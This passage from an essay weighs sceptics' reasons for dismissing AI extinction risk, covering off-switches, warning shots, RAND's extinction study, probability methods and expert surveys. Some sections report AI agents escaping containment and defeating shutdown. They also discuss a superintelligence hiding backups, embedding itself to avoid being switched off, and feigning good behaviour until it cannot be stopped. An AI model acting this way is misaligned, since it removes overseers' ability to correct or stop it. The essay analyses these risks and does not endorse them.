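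They find deciding not to build a superintelligence more promising, but this requires people to recognise a dangerous AI in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have surprised developers before, and researchers' tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement may be even harder to achieve. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit where Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models, but no leading laboratory joined.

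A bigger problem is that the premises establish at most that people *can* prevent the disaster, while dismissing the risk requires some reason to think they will. A factory's owners, for example, may have ten chances to repair a faulty boiler and take none of them.

Having several checkpoints also helps less if they all fail for the same reason. A company racing a rival has a motive to build the AI, give it more resources and delay shutting it down. Some checkpoints also have no obvious moment of decision. For example, nobody will vote on whether to automate the whole economy. The argument supports a low estimate only if the sceptic can name who would step in and what would make them do it.

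### The danger lies in people

Other sceptics say that people should worry about human failings rather than about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, carelessness, greed and malice. The argument has four premises:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty is also at work.
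2. If that is so, reducing the relevant frailties will reduce the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If reducing them lowers the risk and is worth doing anyway, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to do so. (The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a separate argument.)

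Much of this is sensible. Someone may give an AI the wrong instructions, and the AI may follow them exactly. A rogue politician could misuse an AI well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Both kinds of disaster would be less likely if companies checked their work more carefully and governments regulated more wisely.

But blaming human frailty doesn't show that the risk is small. It only moves the risk from the machine to the people around it. Human error plays a part in most road accidents, but that doesn't make roads safe. To justify a low probability this way, a sceptic would have to show that people will be careful, honest and well informed when it matters. Since the argument starts from the observation that they often aren't, it may even support a higher estimate.

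Swoboda and colleagues also question the premises, since several researchers could each do something reasonable, without knowing of the others, and together produce something dangerous. If a defender answers that failing to coordinate is also a frailty, then every harm that technology has ever done counts as human frailty, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. Working out which frailties matter most might require studying the takeover scenarios that defenders of the argument say to neglect.

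Humanity may also be unable to fix some of its weaknesses in time. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent AI researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. This gives little reason to trust humanity to judge the risk correctly, and if it misjudges the risk from a superintelligence, it may not get a second attempt.

### Someone can always turn it off

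In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, responded to the idea that AI could cause human extinction by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. This objection has considerable merit. The most capable models run in large data centres, which have known addresses, use as much electricity as a town and need staff to run them. Cutting the power stops the computation, however clever the AI is, and nobody has to understand or correct its aims first.

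In 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents had left restricted environments and that an automatic shutdown had failed (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026; TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). One escape came about a month after OpenAI announced improvements to its safeguards. Safeguards at a leading company can therefore fail, even after the company has strengthened them.

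These incidents don't show that people could not regain control. OpenAI moved to shut down the agents it discovered in July and paused training for two weeks. After the September escape, it stopped its most capable models again and resumed training on October 1 after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Stronger precautions may also have been possible. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI contractor, once audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants. She told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet, and that big technology companies have a very different idea of what is safe. If she is right, better engineering could prevent many of these failures. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, agrees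 that stronger containment is necessary, but he thinks people should also prepare for a time when even the best practices aren't good enough.

For a shutdown to work, somebody has to notice the problem in time, be willing to accept the losses from stopping, and be able to reach every running copy. OpenAI lost some weeks of training when it stopped its models, but turning off an AI that hospitals, banks and power grids depended on could be a disaster in itself. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might embed itself in such systems. They also expect it to store backups in many places before anyone tries to turn it off.

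The off switch is even less useful against misuse. Once a developer has released a model for download, it can't turn off the copies on other people's machines, and a criminal running a copy won't want to turn it off. Turning off a computer also doesn't stop a virus that somebody has already released. By 2023 Schmidt himself was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly because of malicious users.

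The off switch is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's AI systems could take over, but it does little to justify dismissing the risk that people will misuse them. People might have to switch off a superintelligence before they were sure that they needed to.

### Smaller disasters would warn us first

Richards and colleagues write that people "will know in advance" when extinction by AI is becoming a more credible concern. Experience in other fields partly supports this. Small accidents usually outnumber large ones, and flying became safer in part because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their practices.

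A warning can only work like that if people outside the company hear about it. Booth reports that many people called the July incident at OpenAI a "warning shot", yet OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the incident, but the final version did not, after lobbying by OpenAI and others. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, so the public had been getting fewer warnings than the company.

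People also have to agree on what the warning means. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, took the July incident as a wake-up call about losing control of powerful AI. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), drew no such lesson from that summer's incidents. He called the fear that AI systems will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense" and wanted attention to go to near-term risks such as cybersecurity. Both readings are reasonable. Agents got out, which worries Hobbhahn, but the immediate damage was limited, which fits Kaplan's view that the real problem is ordinary security. Because the incident fits both views, it is unlikely to get the two sides to agree on expensive measures.

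Warnings did lead to some action. After its agents affected the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published its findings and planned changes to security, monitoring and alignment in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by AI models and planned to track such behaviour regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). These are useful steps, roughly in proportion to the damage so far. But preventing an extreme AI scenario might take far more, such as several companies or countries giving up a technology that earns them a fortune. The public would probably not see that as justified until an incident had hurt a lot of people, and that incident would have to happen while there was still time to act.

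Sometimes no such warning would come. A capable AI that expected people to stop it would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. Someone planning to release a pathogen has good reason to keep the plan secret, and the first release might be the disaster. If people lost control by handing AI one task after another, each step could look routine, leaving no single event to investigate. People can also get used to frequent harmless incidents.

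Clumsy AI systems are the most likely to give themselves away, but they are also the least able to threaten everyone. It is therefore reasonable to expect some trouble before an AI takeover, and some has already occurred in 2026. It takes much more optimism to expect that trouble to be clear enough and early enough for people to act, and there is little basis for that optimism when the danger is people misusing AI.

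### Nothing could kill everyone

Even if nobody stopped it, extinction would require the death of every human, including people on remote islands and in polar research stations. Richards and colleagues find that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, because it gets its resources from people, can't physically hunt anyone, and has a climate impact that people control. They consider extinction by a superintelligence extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

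In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this example to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win. It also shows that a large enough change to the environment can cause a mass extinction without intelligence or hostility.

Marcus complains that people who predict extinction repeatedly underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, although they are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines. He considers the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt to explain how AI would kill everyone, but he finds its explanation unconvincing. People who share the book's view often reply that nobody can predict the moves of a much better chess player,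 only that the player will win. But the rules of chess guarantee that winning moves exist. In the real world, there may be no sequence of actions that would kill everybody, or none that an AI could carry out.

RAND, an American research organisation known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, looked for such moves in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then they tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count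 the collapse of society as extinction.

They examined three means:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive. The explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them too.
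- **Climate change.** Faster warming from carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But there are far more powerful greenhouse gases, and industry could make enough of them to leave no habitable refuge.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not completely out of the question, which is some comfort. But the sceptics who designed the test expected it to confirm that extinction is physically impossible, and that claim failed. The result doesn't give a probability, and it covers only three known means of causing extinction. A superintelligence might find others, though people who rely on unknown means have to admit that no evidence could count against their argument.

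The team also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to acquire that objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and hide what it was doing for long enough while persuading people to help it. It would also have to keep going without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps without intending to.

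These requirements are hard to meet. An AI would have to keep running after people were gone, which probably makes extinction by AI alone unlikely for as long as machines depend on human workers. Malicious users would reduce what the AI has to supply, though, because people who want to kill everyone already have the objective and can contribute money, labor and access to buildings.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, address the question that Marcus says nobody answers well. They wrote the paper for people who hear about extinction by AI and ask "But how?" They sort events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans into five classes, according to whether the killing is intended by no one, by states, by other institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by the AI itself. Every such event falls into at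 least one class.

The list doesn't give probabilities, and a class could contain no realistic scenario, but it helps check how much a reason for dismissal covers. The expectation that AI would preserve the humans it depends on applies only when the AI itself decides whether to kill, not when states at war or individuals with a grudge against humanity do. The physical argument covers much more, because people on a remote island are equally hard to reach no matter who is trying to kill them.

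Vermeer's statement that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident doesn't rule out the class in which nobody intends to kill, because RAND studied deliberate uses of three particular means. Critch and Tsimerman include deaths that many people come to accept as a side effect of industrial progress, which is closer to what happened in the Devonian.

Human resilience is a good reason to think a disaster caused by AI would probably not cause human extinction, especially in the near future. But it doesn't make extinction nearly impossible, and the people who looked hardest for proof that it does didn't find any.

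### Short of extinction

By RAND's figures, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would not cause extinction, because the 800,000 survivors would be enough for the species to recover. Nearly eight billion people would still be dead, which Critch and Tsimerman would count as killing almost everyone. About 800 million deaths, a tenth as many, would be enough for a global catastrophe.

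The obstacles that make extinction so hard matter far less to an attacker who needs to kill only one person in ten. Isolated communities could save the species, but they hold such a tiny share of the world's population that their survival would barely change the death toll. The attacker could ignore them, and wouldn't need machines that could keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer calls the nuclear case "cataclysmic", although he expects humanity to survive it.

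Several sceptics say they expect serious harm. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could be involved in the deaths of millions of people, and think flawed systems of limited intelligence are more likely than a superintelligence to cause them. On October 5, less than a month after telling readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, Marcus warned that AI would lead to deaths and that letting companies police themselves wasn't enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Neither warning is a prediction of 800 million deaths, but a leader who hears that humanity would survive still needs to ask how many people the speaker expects to die.

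## Turning the reasons into a probability

Most of the reasons given for dismissing an extreme AI scenario make it less likely but don't rule it out. A sceptic who accepts several of them can estimate a probability by multiplying the chances that each one fails, checking whether they could all fail together, and allowing for the chance that the whole argument is wrong. The estimate will be rough because its inputs are judgements, but making it helps the sceptic see which judgements matter most and catch some very large errors.

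### Multiply the chances

An extreme AI scenario needs all four claims to be true: enough power, harmful aims, nobody stopping it in time, and no recovery. Suppose a sceptic gives the first claim an 18% chance, and each later claim an 18% chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance of all four is then 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.1%. The sceptic can reach a risk this low while being only 82% sure of each reason for reassurance.

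*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, does the same calculation from the opposite end, starting with four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

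They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins in turn. Heads on any coin saves humanity and ends the game, while four tails in a row destroy it. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance of tails on each coin, multiplied together. Cappelen and colleagues worked it out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
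|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a story comes true if the earlier ones have failed. The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Multiplied across the four stories, that difference makes the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction 6,561 times as high as the strong optimist's.

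These figures cover the next few thousand years, and "destruction" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of human autonomy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million could still accept the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues think there is at least a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity. They argue that anyone who sees at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but many sceptics would readily be that confident. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown high confidence in alignment to be unreasonable, since nation states also seek power and that alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity.

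### Check whether the reasons could fail together

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier claims are true. People tend to estimate each claim's probability separately and then multiply, which gives the wrong result when one cause could make all the claims true at once.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI progresses much faster than expected, and that in this case each of the four claims has a 60% chance. In the other 95% of cases each has a chance of about 15.8%, so the average is still 18%, and a sceptic considering any one claim alone would still say 18%. But the chance of all four is now:

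0.05 × 0.6⁴ + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ ≈ 0.65% + 0.06% ≈ 0.7%

That is about seven times the earlier answer, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely case of fast progress. If AI has become powerful enough to do the harm, that is evidence of fast progress, so the sceptic should raise the probability of the second claim from 18% to 23%. By the same reasoning, the third should be 35% and the fourth 49%. Multiplying 18%, 23%, 35% and 49% also gives 0.7%.

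Fast progress is a plausible shared cause of failure because it would leave less time to make AI safe, pass laws or notice trouble. Another is that people may plan to use AI to supervise AI. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts from the moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of destruction and supposes that half the ways of overseeing AI depend on having an aligned AI to do the work. If alignment fails, those methods fail too, so oversight's chance of success drops from 50% to 25% and the chance of destruction rises to 9.4%. Adding methods that depend on a research ban raises it to 10.4%. The figures depend on how Grossi divides up the methods, and he concedes that treating the groups as equally likely is controversial, but he is right that this kind of dependence raises the chance of destruction.

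Grossi also notes that a failed ban could make things worse. Research would lose its funding, powerful AI might arrive anyway, and people would understand it less well than if they had kept studying it.

Links between the claims can also lower the risk. If an AI with harmful aims causes an obvious accident early on, people are more likely to stop the next one. A sceptic who relies on this should raise their estimate of the chance that people step in, given that AI has harmful aims, and be ready to explain why the accident would come early enough.

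### Long chains and missing routes

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost anything look improbable. In 1939 a cautious physicist could have listed six conditions for building an atomic bomb before the end of the coming war. A chain reaction had to work, a government had to pay for the project, somebody had to find enough uranium, somebody had to separate out the useful part, the design had to work, and all this had to happen in time. Giving each condition a 50% chance would have put the overall chance at 1.6%, yet the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, before the war ended.

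Unlikely things happen, so one success doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But 50% was probably too low for the later steps, because a government committed enough to build enormous factories would also put its best people on the remaining problems. People are reluctant to say 95% about anything uncertain, and if they give every step only 70%, the probability of completing ten steps is below 3%. It helps to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened and then ask how hard the next one would be.

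The chain also leaves out alternative routes. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how the Americans pursued several ways of enriching uranium at the same time. They gave up on centrifuges, but electromagnetic separation and gas diffusion worked. They also built a plutonium bomb, which didn't need enriched uranium. If three methods each have an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, so an estimate that considered only one method would be too low.

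People who estimate AI risk disagree in the same way. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats disaster as requiring all of six conditions, while Nate Soares lists several conditions and thinks any one would be enough. Critch and Tsimerman sort killing into five classes by who, if anyone, intends it, and point out that survival requires preventing all five. If each class had a 0.1% chance, the total would be about 0.5%, and a chain of conditions that covered only an AI deciding to kill would account for only a fifth of that.

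The four claims are general enough to cover every route to disaster, but a person who pictures only a robot uprising while estimating their probabilities will still leave out the others. Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that people who multiply the steps to disaster tend to underestimate the risk because they overlook other routes to it, while people who list ways to survive tend to overestimate the risk because they overlook some of those ways. They might not consider, for example, that many superhuman AIs might keep one another in check even if none of them cared about people.

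Dung recommends doing both calculations and treating the results as a lower and an upper bound. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. (They are true bounds only if the individual guesses are sound, which is asking a lot.)

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that they have given an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for an entirely different reason. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because we know from experience why guests miss parties but have no experience of a society living through the arrival of superintelligence. Grossi shows how much an unknown story could lower the estimate. Giving "something else saves us" a 50%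 chance halves 6.25% to about 3.1%, but if that something else is four separate stories at 50% each, the estimate falls to 0.4%.

### Allow for a flawed argument

Some sceptics give a much smaller number, such as one in a million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why a listener shouldn't simply adopt it. An expert's calculation gives the chance of disaster assuming the argument behind it is sound, and that argument might be flawed.

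Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the expert's figure, and P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Suppose the expert's figure is one in a million, the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 2%:

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

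The answer is a thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise estimate of the first term would make no practical difference.

The correction matters much less for larger estimates. With the same inputs, it raises the 0.7% from the example with fast progress to about 0.8%. It therefore makes little difference to a sceptic's estimate of around 1%, but a sceptic who says "one in a million" needs an extraordinarily reliable argument.

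Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often arguments go wrong. Researchers studying medical journals estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. The underlying theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. Arguments about future AI have no theory nearly as well tested as Kelvin's physics, so 5% is probably a low estimate of the chance that a sceptic's argument is flawed.

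A second, independent argument can reduce the problem a lot. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. If the risk is still 2% when both are flawed, the overall risk falls to about 0.005%. But this works only if the arguments don't share an assumption. "AI won't become powerful soon" and "we'll have plenty of time to stop it" could both fail if progress is faster than expected.

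### Colliders and the burning sky

Ord and colleagues tried their method on particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. In 1999, physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars.

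That calculation took about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk itself.

Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected the argument and found an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion held even though the argument for it was flawed, so a flaw in a sceptic's case about AI doesn't by itself show that its conclusion is wrong.

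A later dispute concerned black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰, a 1 followed by forty zeros. That figure can only be the risk assuming the argument behind it is sound, because any human argument has a far greater chance than that of being wrong.

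The published analysis by Steven Giddings and Mangano was more careful and gave three arguments, each in case the previous one failed. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, a dangerous one would have to shed its electric charge in a way that known physics seems to rule out. If it could do that, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed some very old stars that astronomers can still see.

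Ord and colleagues praised this approach but asked for further analysis, without claiming that the collider was dangerous. As an illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The Earth then had 6.5 billion people, so that limit would require a risk below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the argument had just a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the risk if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had made a case for that.

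Physicists had faced a similar worry in 1942. Edward Teller, who was working on the American bomb, noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or sea that would spread around the world. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that it couldn't. A 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin concluded that the reaction would always lose more energy than it gained. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report as calling it a "disquieting feature" that the ratio of energy lost to energy gained fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. The report ended by calling for more work.

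People later disagreed about how confident the scientists had been. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical work, said in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever". (That article gives the odds as one in three million, so even the number in the story isn't secure.)

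Bethe was describing the risk if the physics was right, but Ord also asks how likely the physics was to be wrong. The scientists worked in secret with no outside review, and they wanted the bomb to go ahead. In 1954, with more knowledge and far more time, Los Alamos predicted a yield of about 5 megatons for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test and got 15. The usual explanation is that the designers ignored reactions in one form of lithium, though *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) re-examines it. Ord thinks the 1942 team should have got the chance of a major error below 1%, and he doubts that it did.

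One wrong forecast of a bomb's yield is limited evidence about whether a different calculation was right. In 1979, two physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction, but their work wasn't available in 1942. Ord suggests that the project could have set up one team to argue against the bomb and another to redo the analysis independently. A government relying on a single reassuring report about AI could do the same.

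### Correct the alarming arguments too

Arguments that disaster is likely can be flawed too. Suppose a worried researcher argues that the chance of catastrophe is 50%. A listener gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%. The listener's overall estimate is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 5%. This is a tenth of the researcher's figure, but still well above 0.1%, even though the listener thinks the argument is probably wrong.

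The result now depends mostly on the 10%, so debate should focus on that number. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little evidence for the claim in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These critics have a commercial stake in AI, but a reader who is still persuaded by them to lower the 10% to 1% gets about 0.6% instead of 5%.

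### Don't assign zero

An expert who calls a scenario impossible is setting P(X|A) to zero. The formula shows that P(X) can still be above zero, because the argument for impossibility might be wrong. A listener who sets P(X) to zero makes a worse mistake by ignoring that possibility.

People update a probability by multiplying the odds by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose someone starts at one in a million and then sees something a thousand times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The odds rise to about one in a thousand. Someone who starts at zero stays there after seeing the same evidence, because zero multiplied by a thousand is still zero. No experiment, accident or confession by a developer could change that person's mind. Evidence also can't lower the estimate of a worried researcher who starts at 100%.

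One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) considered people ruling out catastrophe as impossible "the biggest risk". That is a little strong, since not everyone who says "impossible" means a probability of zero. Asking what evidence would change their minds is an easy way to find out whether they do.

### The guess inside the formula

A good objection is that P(X|not A) is a guess, the formula provides no way to check it, and a large enough guess can make any fear look serious. In the one-in-a-million example, assuming a 0.01% risk if the argument is flawed gives a total risk of about six in a million, while assuming 20% gives 1%.

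If an argument that disaster is improbable has a 5% chance of being flawed, allowing for that chance can raise the estimated probability of disaster by at most five percentage points, even if disaster is certain whenever the argument fails. Justifying a high estimate requires showing that the argument is likely to be wrong, which usually means finding a flaw in it.

Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing that, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out. AI is different because even RAND's sceptics couldn't rule out every way it might cause extinction.

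Acting on rough numbers is not unusual. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.

The listener should base the guess on whatever other reasons for safety remain, because the failure of one argument isn't itself evidence of danger. Suppose a sceptic's whole case is that AI will never become powerful enough. If that is wrong, the other three claims still have to come true, and at 18% each their combined chance is about 0.6%. That is a much better starting point than 20% chosen because it sounds cautious, though the three claims need the same check for shared causes. If AI did become powerful after experts had called it impossible, their assurances about its aims and about stopping it would also deserve less trust.

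## Comparing the result with expert estimates

A sceptic who has worked out a probability, such as the 0.7% in the example with fast progress, will probably want to compare it with other people's estimates. Researchers have collected many of these since 2022, and the medians for the worst outcomes run from about 0.1% to 25%, or higher among groups that are especially worried about AI. The medians differ partly because the groups disagree and partly because they answered different questions. Some estimated the chance of extinction, some the chance of a global catastrophe, and some the chance of a loss of control that people might survive.

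### The objections AI researchers accept

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about reasons more than probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 respondents, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Their answers included these:

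| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

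(AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.)

None of the first four objections had majority support. The 43% and the 77% add up to 120%, so at least roughly a fifth of respondents must think that the risks are overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them.

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that it will have no goals, that we can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect self-preservation drives and to want researchers to worry. A sceptic's three objections could therefore fail together if they all come from picturing AI as ordinary software and that picture is wrong.

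Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among respondents who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The causation could also run the other way, since people who find a subject silly don't read much about it. Safety researchers both know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, so including them would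 produce a correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship programme that hosted Field's project.

A small experiment within the survey counts somewhat against the idea that ignorance is the main cause. Most respondents read a short warning about technology, and the rest read a neutral news article. The warnings had no clear effect on their views. The test was weak, though, because respondents read for only five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

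The survey had a 10% response rate, so a leader can't use these percentages to judge what AI researchers in general think. The survey does give a leader reason to ask a dismissive expert which safety arguments they have read and where those arguments go wrong. A good answer is a better reason to trust the expert than their job title.

### The 5% from AI researchers

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. In one version of a question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher than the median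 because a minority gave very large numbers. The question had no end date, so a respondent could have been thinking of 2040 or of the year 3000.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' complaints about a survey by AI Impacts, which had invited about 20,000 people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who expect doom. He also doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether AI researchers are worried, and that at least one survey should measure this. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but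 the results are much better evidence about researchers' opinions than about AI.

The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered almost the same question. Before the event started, their median answer was already between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' figure. The audience was self-selected, since people who think the idea is nonsense tend not to attend such events.

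An official who reads the expert polls and then asks a chatbot for an estimate is probably getting the same evidence twice. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary far less than the human experts' do, probably because the models were trained on the same published polls. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

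### The 2022 tournament

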